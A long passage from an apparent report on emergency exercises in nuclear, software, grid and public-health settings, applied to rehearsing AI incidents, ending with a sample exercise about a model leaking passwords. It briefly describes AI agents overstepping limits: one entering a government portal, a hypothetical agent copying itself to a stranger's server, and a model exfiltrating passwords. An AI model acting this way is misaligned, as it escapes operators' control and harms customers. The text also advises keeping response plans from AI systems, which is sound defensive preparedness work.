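**Unknown accident sequences.** Nuclear planners can choose scenarios from detailed studies of how a core might melt. AI planners have nothing comparable, so they can't claim that their scenarios cover the most likely accidents. This matters less for exercises than one might expect, since American plants had those studies and still had not rehearsed a blackout lasting days or an accident at several reactors. Almost any scenario can also usefully test whether the duty engineer may stop the model without her manager. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which planners try a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. A small team could apply the idea with little effort by running one containment plan against five different causes of the same leak.

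AI agents can act faster than a response team can assemble. An agent that takes one action every two seconds completes 450 in the fifteen minutes a team may need to join a call, and 40 copies complete 18,000. Practice cannot get people onto the call before the first action, so an exercise has to test decisions people made earlier, such as which limits trigger an automatic stop and who may override it. Many AI incidents are slow, however. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had entered an Australian government portal, and the nuclear industry's model, in which people gather, assess and decide, suits such a case well.

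**Adversaries.** Having an attacker makes little difference to whether exercises transfer, because nuclear plants already have to rehearse hostile action. But it does affect how organisers run them because, unlike an earthquake, an intruder or a misbehaving agent may change course when it meets a good defence. A fixed list of injects represents this badly, so it is better to have a person play the attacker and react freely. Organisers should also keep some details of the response plan from anyone the plan is meant to stop, including any AI system that can read the company's documents.

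The NRC can require a nuclear plant to hold an exercise, send evaluators and make the plant correct what they find. AI law has mostly concentrated on disclosure. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code gives providers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines make good injects, but nobody checks beforehand whether a company could meet them. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, so officials can evidently stop a model even though they can't make its developer rehearse. A company can still hold exercises and invite outside evaluators, but nobody can insist that it do so when budgets are tight.

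### Breaking real systems on purpose

Software engineers also rehearse for failures, and their practice is more demanding than the nuclear industry's in one respect, which is that they deliberately cause faults in a running system to see whether it keeps working. This is called chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its own servers at random during working hours. Engineers typically choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed, and predict that it will stay steady. They then cause a fault that affects a small part of the system, and stop the test if the measure falls too far.

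Software engineers can usually restore what they break, so they can rehearse some failures by causing them. Reactor operators test pumps and generators, but they cannot damage a core to find out how their staff respond. Even a test of safety equipment can be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running.

Google began its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, known as DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, wrote in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that once a year, over several days, hundreds of staff disabled real systems and kept important experts and managers from helping. At first, organisers asked only that teams running major public services write safe tests, even though some turned out to be useless. They introduced larger outages once more teams had joined.

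A technical team reviewed every test, and each needed a plan for reversing it. Engineers could first run a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, though a sandbox may be set up differently from the live system and give a misleading result. Coordinators scheduled the tests so that they would not conflict. During the event, specialists in a command centre watched all the tests and, when something unexpected happened, reversed the test or repaired the damage.

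Services known to be unable to survive a test could skip it by declaring a failure, but no service could skip a test by declaring that it would pass. This rule prevents pointless outages, but an exemption can easily become permanent. An organiser who copies the rule should record each exemption as a failure in the after-action report, with a repair date.

In one test, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams had planned to move their services to their office workstations. Those backups failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters, which an earthquake would probably have affected too. The outage also disrupted the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. With no work they could do, the engineers all went to dinner at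 once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

The trouble was organizational as well as technical. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the setting that redirected them depended on a system that was down. A system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because all the approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers.

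The tests also give the third premise some of its clearest support. Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line held only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone else had to listen to the hold music. During a simulated power cut at a data centre, staff needed to buy large amounts of diesel and did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card. A reviewer could have read all of these plans and found nothing wrong. The examples come from the programme's leader, who presumably picked memorable ones, so they show what live tests can find but are weak evidence of how often they find it.

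The tests caused problems, including accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue. Real disasters also remained a source of lessons. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012, "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

This method leaves out many AI failures. Engineers can safely inject a fault only if they can undo it. They can disconnect the model from the paging service and reconnect it, but they cannot undo a leak of customers' passwords. The usual measures of normal service may also miss such a leak, since a model can answer every request promptly while leaking passwords. To test whether the monitors and staff would notice, engineers would have to make an isolated copy of the model leak invented passwords.

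Google's tests also leave out people outside the company. Its accounts describe engineers, managers and internal business staff, but no regulator asking for an explanation and no patient waiting while a nurse works without her triage tool. Google could accept some lost revenue as the cost of learning, but a provider has no right to accept a risk to a hospital's patients on their behalf. Engineers therefore have the least room to deliberately break the services whose failure would do the most harm. For those services, the nuclear industry's method of simulating events and having people play the outsiders remains the better choice.

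### The electricity grid as a middle case

The North American electricity grid lies somewhere between a reactor and an AI service. It is a network with many owners and human adversaries, and its operators need a careful plan to restart it after a large blackout. The industry has held a joint exercise, GridEx, every two years since November 2011. The organiser is the information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards.

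The most recent exercise, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop for executives the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* describes the goal as testing the grid's resilience against a coordinated attack by a hostile state.

The GridEx format can exercise hundreds of separate organisations at once, a problem that AI providers and their customers also face. Players stay at their own workplaces and follow a common story, and each organisation adapts the events to its own equipment. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) describes the plan of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its scenario combined cyberattacks, attacks on substations, wildfires and a heatwave with disrupted communications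 and the loss of a software tool. Each participating organisation was to write one to three injects (scripted events) of its own. An AI provider could similarly announce that its model had stopped at 10 a.m. and let each customer write what happens next on its own premises.

PJM also scheduled a telephone test about two weeks before the exercise. This keeps trivial faults from disrupting the exercise, but an exercise on disrupted communications should reveal numbers that don't work. Organisers who test the phones in advance should therefore record any failures as results.

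Small organisations can take part as well. Graham (2025), in *GridEx VIII*, describes "GridEx-in-a-Box", a reduced version with ready-made injects for utilities that cannot spare the staff to write their own. Many companies that use AI have the same shortage of staff. Graham also notes that one of the industry's security standards requires a test of incident response plans at least every 15 months, and that GridEx can count towards it. Utilities therefore have an enforceable duty to test their plans, but can do so in several ways, including a tabletop. A duty with that flexibility would probably suit AI better than the NRC's prescribed list of scenarios.

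Exercises can reveal problems that more practice won't solve. NERC's report on the GridEx VIII exercise, published on 2 March 2026 according to the American Public Power Association, gives an example. In one scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station, Utility Dive reports. Players found that agencies gave differing guidance on which detection equipment they could legally use. US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one until it has landed. Rehearsing the attack would not improve their response, because they lack the legal authority to act. NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the US and Canadian governments identify lawful technology and clarify what help they would provide. AI exercises may well uncover similar gaps, for instance if an agent has copied itself to a stranger's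 server and the provider learns that it has no right to log in and delete the copy.

Communications have come up in successive GridEx exercises. After the 2021 exercise, a senior CISA official stressed the need to know the minimum communications required at each location to restore power, according to Utility Dive. Recommendations from the executives' tabletop in 2023 included options for maintaining voice and data links, Daily Energy Insider reports, and PJM's plan for 2025 again included disrupted communications. The industry may have been slow to fix the problem, or organisers may keep testing communications because they are important. Either way, the electricity sector does not consider the matter settled, even though it has had far more practice than AI developers.

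The electricity industry treats recovery much more seriously than nuclear planners have. Its 2023 exercise tested what operators and governments would need to do to restore the grid after a severe attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. This is probably because a blackout keeps doing harm until the power returns, so restoring service is the emergency response. After a reactor accident, the urgent work is to stop the release and protect people nearby. An AI incident can resemble either. Containment ends the leak when a model exposes passwords, but a hospital that has lost its triage tool faces an emergency until a safe service returns.

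Restarting a dead grid is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start without it. They use one of these to supply a larger station, connect just enough customers to balance its output, and repeat this until they can join the separate areas. If they connect too many customers too soon, the area can black out again.

Operators practise restoring the grid separately from GridEx. In the drills that PJM held in autumn 2025, each company first recorded the state of its own system, then reported every hour on its strategy and on how much generation and demand it had restored. PJM (2026) reported that newer operators learned to balance generation and demand, and that some companies found their restoration plans needed more detail. A joint study by regulators had recommended more simulator training for restarts in extreme cold.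 In a later presentation, PJM (2026) raised the possibility of alternating the drills between spring and winter conditions from year to year.

An AI provider could adopt the hourly report almost unchanged, with customers restored in place of megawatts. Its exercises should also vary in what is still available after the outage. The National Academies observe that after some outages operators cannot see the state of their system, while after others the monitors work but spare parts run out. The equivalents for an AI provider would be a restart without logs and a restart with good logs but too few engineers or servers. The comparison with electricity is limited because players restarting a model also have to decide whether it is safe to use, whereas restored electricity is the same as before.

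Electricity companies also practice against real attacks without endangering the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* describes Liberty Eclipse, an annual exercise on Plum Island, New York, in which specialists attack equipment that closely resembles the utilities' own systems. The exercise grew out of a military research project on restarting the grid after a cyberattack. The attackers range from noisy amateurs to a skilled intruder who tries to stay hidden. This approach combines the realism of Google's exercises with the safety of a simulation. Software companies can build such a replica far more cheaply than utilities can, because they mostly need to reproduce code.

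### What transfers, and in what form

The principles that transfer best concern people. Staff in any of these industries may fail to find the plan, lack the authority to carry it out or depend on a colleague who is away. Developers can therefore adopt several practices with little change. They can have staff perform a procedure instead of describing it, remove an expert from an exercise without warning, agree in advance who notifies whom, and correct faults without blaming whoever revealed them. Even a company that sells only a triage tool has enough reason to adopt these practices, whether or not AI is as dangerous as nuclear power.

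Most of the formal exercise structure needs redesign. Developers should plan around a map of dependencies instead of a fixed site, and replace the long exercise cycle with technical checks at each release and less frequent exercises for decision-makers. They also need an attacker who can react, and automatic limits for events that move too fast for people to meet and decide. Recovery should follow the electricity industry's model wherever customers depend on the service. The same programme should include live fault tests, but only for faults that engineers can reverse and services whose interruption would not hurt anyone.

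Two features of nuclear preparedness do not transfer to AI at present. AI planners cannot justify their choice of scenarios with a well-studied set of accident sequences, so a good result in one exercise is weak evidence of how the next accident would go. A developer also cannot rehearse shutting down a model whose weights are public. The obstacle to compulsory exercises under an outside evaluator, by contrast, is legal, and legislators could remove it.

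## Evidence that exercises improve real responses

Many studies find that participants feel more confident after an exercise, and there is some evidence that they perform better in the next one. There is much less evidence that their organisations handle real emergencies better, since these are rare and impossible to schedule.

### Confidence and performance in exercises

Organisers usually measure confidence with a questionnaire at the end of the exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. Confidence has some value, because a duty manager who is sure of her role may act sooner. But these participants were guessing about their preparedness, since they had not yet faced the emergency.

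Reviews have found little rigorous research on exercises. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on how to design better exercises and found 15 suitable studies. Ten described a single exercise each, and most of the exercises were tabletops. Only six studies included enough information to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria. The researchers excluded studies that reported only an exercise's outcomes, so their review cannot establish how well exercises work, but they note that few researchers have studied the effect of exercises on real emergencies.

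*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and concludes that exercises are undoubtedly an excellent way to improve disaster planning and response. "Undoubtedly" seems too strong, because the review also concludes that exercises need more rigorous evaluation.

Researchers have to test people more than once to find out whether they perform better. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a study that tested participants' knowledge before and after training and scored their skills in disaster exercises against a checklist. The study found that participants became better prepared, but they received training as well as exercises, so the exercises may account for only part of the improvement. In cybersecurity, *Nearly 80% of security leaders report high confidence in their AI defenses*,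 a company release in Disaster Recovery Journal, says that each full simulation raises a team's readiness score by 3 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gains early on. That is plausible, but the company sets the test, and teams may partly be learning how to do well on it.

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) examined what distinguishes successful teams. The study covered 23 teams, with 76 members in total, mostly students, in five exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team spent about 90 minutes handling a simulated cyber incident by emailing fictional colleagues and using simplified software tools. The researchers recorded which of up to 18 key tasks each team completed. They also compared the kind of thinking each task required with the most demanding kind in the team's emails. The two could differ,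 for example, if a team only requested a log file when it needed to judge whether to inform the authorities.

Each step of mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a 35% drop in the odds of completing the task, equivalent to a fall from a 70% chance of success to about 60%. However, the researchers' measures of thinking explained only about 4% of the variation in success. A model that used the wording of the emails and the platform's activity logs predicted success much better. Given a completed task and a failed one, it rated the completed task as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that used only the categories of thinking.

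An organiser could use such a model to notice during play that a team is in trouble. But the results are correlations, so they do not show that changing how a team writes emails would help it. The study also did not test whether teams improved from one exercise to the next or handled real incidents better.

*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 lessons from 25 exercises run on the same software platform. Its total of 743 participants probably counts many students more than once, since four of the exercise types ran in the same university course. The lessons come from participants' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were evaluating a platform they had helped develop.

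Vykopal and colleagues observed that exercises stalled when players missed a step the designer had thought obvious. Teams of three worked best, because some members of larger teams tended to drop out of the discussion. Participants consistently wanted more time afterwards to compare decisions. The researchers think most of the learning happens in that conversation, and warn that without it people may remember the exercise but leave with nothing specific to change at work.

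### Evidence from real emergencies

The United States spent more than $20 billion on health security in the decade or so after 2002, yet the evidence of better disaster response was largely anecdotal, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to compare many responses statistically. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had exercised together believed the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants rated exercises lowest for identifying important gaps, which many organisers regard as the main purpose of an exercise.

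The most informative study of a real emergency was possible because health services in Greater Manchester happened to hold two exercises shortly before the Manchester Arena bombing. The exercises, held in March 2017, used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly senior commanders. Exercise Socrates simulated, in real time, a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

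Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing, and the researchers interviewed 21 of these. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They described following the plan they had recently practised, adapting it on the night and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises.

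Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which overstates it. They asked staff to judge their own response several months later and did not measure how quickly patients reached surgery. The senior commanders at Exercise Elsa may also have felt better prepared than other staff even without the exercise. But the participants credited a particular plan that was only weeks old, which general self-confidence does not explain.

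The emergency services' response to the same attack was much worse. Greater Manchester's police, fire and ambulance services had rehearsed for a terrorist attack in Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016. According to the public inquiry into the bombing, the exercise revealed poor communication between the police duty officer and the other services, which the police did not correct. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was overloaded and the other services could not reach him. Fire crews took more than two hours to arrive at the arena.

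### Exercise Cygnus before Covid-19

Britain rehearsed a pandemic a little over three years before Covid-19. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved about 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other organisations over three days. The scenario began seven weeks into an influenza outbreak that could infect half the population and kill up to 400,000 people. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. One concern was that hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which did not have the capacity to take them.

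The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined what followed. By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of the 22 actions. The government had interrupted much of its pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some of the follow-up did help. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and they based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on it.

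Completing all 22 actions would still have left Britain without a system for mass testing and contact tracing. Players in Cygnus joined when the virus was already widespread, so they never had to decide how to contain it. The inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's strategy assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, and concentrated on coping with the consequences. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise about the coronavirus MERS held earlier in 2016, had raised quarantine and contact tracing, but it influenced planning much less than Cygnus did.

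The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and an action plan within six. Those deadlines would help outsiders notice unfinished work, but would not by themselves widen the range of scenarios chosen.

### Hurricane Pam before Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and flooded New Orleans, more than a million people left their homes, and over 60,000 died. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city 13 months later. Katrina killed far fewer people than the planners projected for Pam, but they correctly predicted that many residents without cars would stay behind and need rescuing from the water.

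Some of this preparation helped. Rescuers used the Pam plan's method of taking people by boat to the nearest high ground and leaving others to move them on. But planners had not finished arranging the onward transport, and thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water. A US House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had not fully implemented the lessons of Pam. The plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived, and a shortage of money had delayed follow-up workshops.

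Pam's planners also concentrated on the period after the storm had struck and gave little attention to moving people without cars out of the city beforehand. Pam was closer to a planning workshop than a test, so participants didn't have to find actual buses and drivers. The planners also assumed that water would flow over the levees without breaking them. In Katrina, floodwalls collapsed and water kept entering the city after the storm surge had begun to fall, so crews had to close the gaps before pumps could clear the water.

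Cygnus and Pam are good evidence of how organisations waste what they learn from exercises, but they don't tell us how often this happens. People investigate such exercises because a disaster followed and the response went badly. If a company holds an exercise, replaces a faulty shutdown tool and later stops an incident in five minutes, nobody has a reason to hold an inquiry.

### Scoring an exercise

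Organisers can rely less on participants' opinions by timing what people do. In the example of the AI provider whose model leaks passwords, evaluators could record five intervals.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | How a team can score well without doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The leak begins | Someone recognises it as a possible incident | A controller points out the alert |
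| Time to declare | Someone recognises it | The duty manager declares an incident | The manager declares one for every alert |
| Time to notify | The declaration | A named person at the customer confirms the message | The team counts an email to an unread mailbox |
| Time to isolate | The declaration | Passwords stop leaving the company | The team stops the clock when it sends the shutdown command |
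| Time to restore | The leak stops | All customers have a safe service again | The team counts only the first customer |

Evaluators should report the slowest warning time as well as the average and the median (the middle value), which can both hide the most serious delay. If four customers receive a warning in five minutes and a hospital receives it after three hours, the average is 40 minutes and the median is five minutes.

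A fast decision is of little use if it is wrong. Evaluators can list beforehand the decisions that would be reasonable at each point, given what the players know, and then mark the actual decisions against that list. At least two people should mark them independently. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, three coders classified the emails with only moderate to substantial agreement, even though they had written definitions.

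The share of corrective actions completed shows whether anything changed after the exercise. For Cygnus, it was 8 out of 22, or 36%. The figure can mislead if an organisation finishes the easy actions first, or marks an action complete when someone has only rewritten a document. For important faults, the organisation should repeat the part of the exercise that failed, preferably with different people. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a procedure for inspectors at nuclear plants, warns that one success by a well-drilled team does not necessarily show that a problem is fixed.

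### The nuclear performance indicator

The NRC's drill and exercise performance indicator scores how well a plant's staff classify an emergency, notify state and local authorities, and recommend measures to protect the public. The score has traditionally been the percentage of these tasks that staff completed accurately and on time over the previous two years, with 90% as the threshold for the best rating. To be on time, a notification must tell the authorities the emergency's severity class within 15 minutes of the declaration. If a call fails because the plant did not keep its telephone list up to date, inspectors treat the delay as a failure to comply.

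Suppose the AI provider adopts a similar score. It holds 20 drills in two years, each with one classification, one notification and one recommendation to customers. Staff complete 57 of the 60 tasks correctly and on time, for a score of

57 ÷ 60 = 95%

In every drill, however, the paging service was working. In the 21st, the organisers switch it off. Nobody can find the duty manager, and the team misses all three deadlines. The score becomes

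57 ÷ 63 ≈ 90.5%

The provider's overall success rate is still above 90%, although its staff have failed every task they have attempted without paging. This is because the 20 easier drills outweigh the one that revealed the fault. Reporting the results by condition would make the fault obvious, since staff completed 57 of 60 tasks with paging and none of the 3 without it.

Besides the percentage, the NRC relies on inspectors who watch the exercise held every two years. They look for controllers who give players hints, which can be grounds for failing a task. They do not disclose the weaknesses they notice until the operator has finished its own critique, because they are also testing whether the operator can find its own faults. The NRC may ask for another exercise if many of the same staff recently practised with most of the same scenario. An AI company could get a similar confidential second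 opinion with little effort by asking an engineer from another team to write down what went wrong before she hears the organisers' account.

### Scripted exercises and false confidence

Critics argue that a team can do well in an exercise because the organisers have removed the difficulties of a real emergency. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made this case about American nuclear plants. Plants schedule their exercises months ahead, during office hours on weekdays, when the most experienced responders are available. The exercises almost always end within a few hours, so they don't test whether a second shift could take over.

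He compares this with a reactor test at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Operators had rehearsed the test in a simulator two days earlier, with a colleague assigned to check each of them. In the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then turned it the wrong way three more times, and the reactor's power rose by 8% in a test that should not have changed it. Some of the people on duty had missed the rehearsals. The rehearsals also never tested the checkers, because the operators made no mistakes for them to catch.

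Scheduled exercises have practical advantages. A company cannot bring together hospitals, cloud suppliers and regulators without giving them a date, and people learning a new plan need some predictability. A script also lets organisers give several teams the same problem and compare the results. Advance notice can also help if staff update the contact list because they know evaluators will check it.

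Lochbaum still thinks the exercises have considerable value, and his proposed changes would keep the announced date. Organisers could remove one or two leading responders, delay others as if they were travelling in at night, or change shifts after three or four hours. His criticism is mainly a warning about how to interpret a good result. If the AI provider's best engineers stop the leak on a Tuesday morning, its managers have learned that the plan can work, but not whether it would work at 3 a.m. with a new employee on duty.

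### How many companies rehearse AI incidents

The claim that 8% of companies regularly run AI incident drills comes from the 2026 State of Cybersecurity survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents said their organisation included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises, and 16% said it planned to start running AI exercises. These are percentages of respondents, not companies, and some respondents may not know what other departments rehearse.

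The results vary by region. Among the 494 European respondents, 5% reported regular exercises and 71% reported none. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* adds that only 3% had mature, formal procedures for AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* gives the 71% without saying that it is the European figure; the worldwide figure is 64%. In India, 21% reported regular exercises, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans*. With only 147 Indian respondents, that figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even if ISACA had chosen them at random.

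Other surveys suggest that few organisations have tested the steps an AI incident would require. ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% of respondents to a separate ISACA poll said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. More than half did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. The poll surveyed more than 3,400 people in auditing, security and related work (ISACA, *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026).

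SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption* reports that 67% of organisations had never tested recovery under real conditions, and that only 15% ran exercises involving all the relevant departments. The figures come from CYGNVS and Marsh Risk, two companies with a commercial interest in incident planning, which analysed more than 9,500 survey responses.

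## Building one exercise and deciding what a programme must cover

An organiser still has to decide which emergency to write about after learning how to make a failure spread, take away the players' chat and start a session on day 10. Choosing either the most likely incident or the most alarming one can lead a company to rehearse the wrong things.

### Choosing a scenario

Likelihood is a good basis for choosing which common incidents to practise. A provider whose login service failed six times last year can expect more failures and should practise for them. Nobody has a comparable record for severe AI incidents, so ranking them by likelihood is guesswork. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials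 judge rarer than once in 100,000 years. Many of the AI risks that worry researchers fall outside those limits.

Choosing scenarios by how alarming they are introduces its own bias. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government adopted for national planning in the mid-2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, so the list of capabilities that officials derived from them also favoured terrorism. RAND builds each of its "Day After" exercises around one acute crisis. That suits a policy discussion, but planners cannot learn from a single crisis which preparations would also help in a different one.

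Mengesha, Collins and colleagues borrow a method from defence planning called capability-based planning. Planners stop asking which emergency will happen and ask what a government would have to be able to do in many different ones. The researchers start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions allow

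2 × 2 × 2 = 8

combinations of answers, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, though the pilot's library has 28 or 29, depending on which part of the paper one follows.

Raters then assess each government capability, such as cutting off a deployed model, against each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Officials can search the resulting large table by whatever rule they prefer, for instance by listing every capability that helps in many scenarios and rarely backfires.

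In the pilot, two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share. In 62% of the loss-of-control pairings, the scenario required a capability that a government could not improvise, compared with 36% of the cyberattack pairings.

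These figures illustrate the method more than they describe the world. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a panel of experts. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, it chose the most severe one, so some of the bias towards alarming events remains. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would draw up a different library and that giving every scenario equal weight is also a judgement.

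The method is meant for governments deciding what to invest in, but an organiser can use a small version to choose scenarios. An AI provider might ask whether an outsider caused the incident, whether it harms people outside the company, and whether the provider can stop it alone. An engineer and a manager could sketch an incident for each of the eight combinations of answers in an afternoon and note what each would require. If six of the eight require staff to reach a customer within the hour, and nobody has ever tried that, the next exercise should include it, whichever of the six the organisers choose. The grid also shows which kinds of incident have been neglected. A company that rehearsed only the password leak, which it can stop by itself, would never practise asking someone else to shut down a copy it doesn't control.

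### Checking that the scenario makes sense

Players soon notice when a scenario contradicts itself, and then they argue with the organisers instead of handling the emergency. American nuclear inspectors look for such contradictions before each biennial exercise. Under an NRC procedure that took effect on 1 July 2026, they spend 10 to 12 hours reviewing the scenario and meet the plant's planners and FEMA about 45 days before the exercise, which leaves time for changes. Most of their checks have a direct equivalent in AI exercises.

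| What NRC inspectors check | Equivalent for the password leak |
|---|---|
| A release does not begin before the failure that causes it | No stolen password turns up before the logs show the model contacting the outside server |
| A release does not stop until someone has dealt with its cause | Passwords keep leaving until the players do something that would really stop them |
| Equipment that relies on lost power stays dead | Every tool that runs on the model stays off after the shutdown, including any the organisers forgot |
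| Radiation readings match the damage to the core | The volume of traffic and the number of complaints match the number of stolen passwords |
| Readings outside the plant follow the wind and the plume's travel time | Customers report trouble only after it could have reached them |
| Tasks take as long as they would in reality | Replacing 3,000 customers' credentials takes as long as it did in the last drill |
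| The scenario differs from those of the last two years | The cause, the hour and the first system to fail all change |

The NRC's 2012 version of the procedure adds two useful rules. Opening conditions should not contain obvious clues to what will break, and players should "earn" their information as far as possible. In an AI exercise, a controller would hand over a log extract only when a player asks for the right system and hours, as she would have to at work.

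NRC inspectors leave the technical data to the plant's own staff. An AI company likewise needs an engineer who isn't a player to check the logs and timings. Late edits need particular care because if the organisers move the shutdown forward by twenty minutes, they may also have to move every later complaint, log entry and phone call.

### A complete exercise

In *Guidance for Preparing Scenarios for Emergency Preparedness Exercises at Nuclear Generating Stations*, a 1986 draft handbook for the NRC, Martin, Hickey and colleagues recommend choosing the participants first, then writing the objectives, describing the events, preparing the data and reviewing the whole. They wanted scenarios to include events and data for reentry and recovery, 25 years before the Fukushima task force found that plants rarely practised either. They also observed that the simulated accident often has to be large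 enough to give outside agencies something to do. Likewise, if a hospital takes part in an AI exercise, the simulated failure has to affect the hospital.

The following exercise uses the AI provider whose model leaks passwords. It has 12 players in four rooms:

- five from the provider: a duty engineer, a duty manager, a security lead, a customer manager and a lawyer;
- two from the cloud host that runs the provider's servers, one at its abuse desk and one in technical support;
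- three from a hospital that uses the model to rank patients: a senior nurse, a bed manager and an IT manager;
- two from a state regulator.

The nurse and the bed manager are included because they would have to do the work by hand. Organisers often leave such people out. In a 2026 survey of industrial companies by the training organisation SANS, leaders said that 83% of their tabletop exercises required IT security staff, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026). All the leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if their office IT systems were fully compromised. Among the 696 practitioners in the main survey, 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The comparison is rough because the sample of leaders was smaller.

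**Objectives.** The provider should stop the leak within 30 minutes of declaring an incident, and warn the hospital before its triage tool stops. The provider's staff should reach a named person at the cloud host without using company chat or email. The lawyer should decide whether the incident starts a legal reporting deadline and give written reasons. In the recovery session, one named person should approve or refuse a restart based on the available evidence.

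The exercise starts at 5:40 p.m. on a Thursday, as the day shift is going home. The provider's usual incident director is on a flight, which the players learn only when they try to call her. Staff chat, paging and the coding assistant all run on the model, and the hospital's bed-booking system reads the triage tool's rankings.

The provider's engineers work on an isolated copy of the model that holds invented passwords, and they use their real backup phones. The nurse ranks 20 invented patients on paper cards. Eight people run the exercise: a lead controller, a controller in each room, two evaluators, and one person who plays every outside caller.

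| Time | Who receives it | Inject | What the player should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:40 p.m. | Duty engineer | An alert shows that the model has contacted an unapproved outside address | Ask for the relevant logs |
| 5:52 | Customer manager | A customer phones because a stranger has used its password | Connect the call with the alert, so that the duty manager declares an incident |
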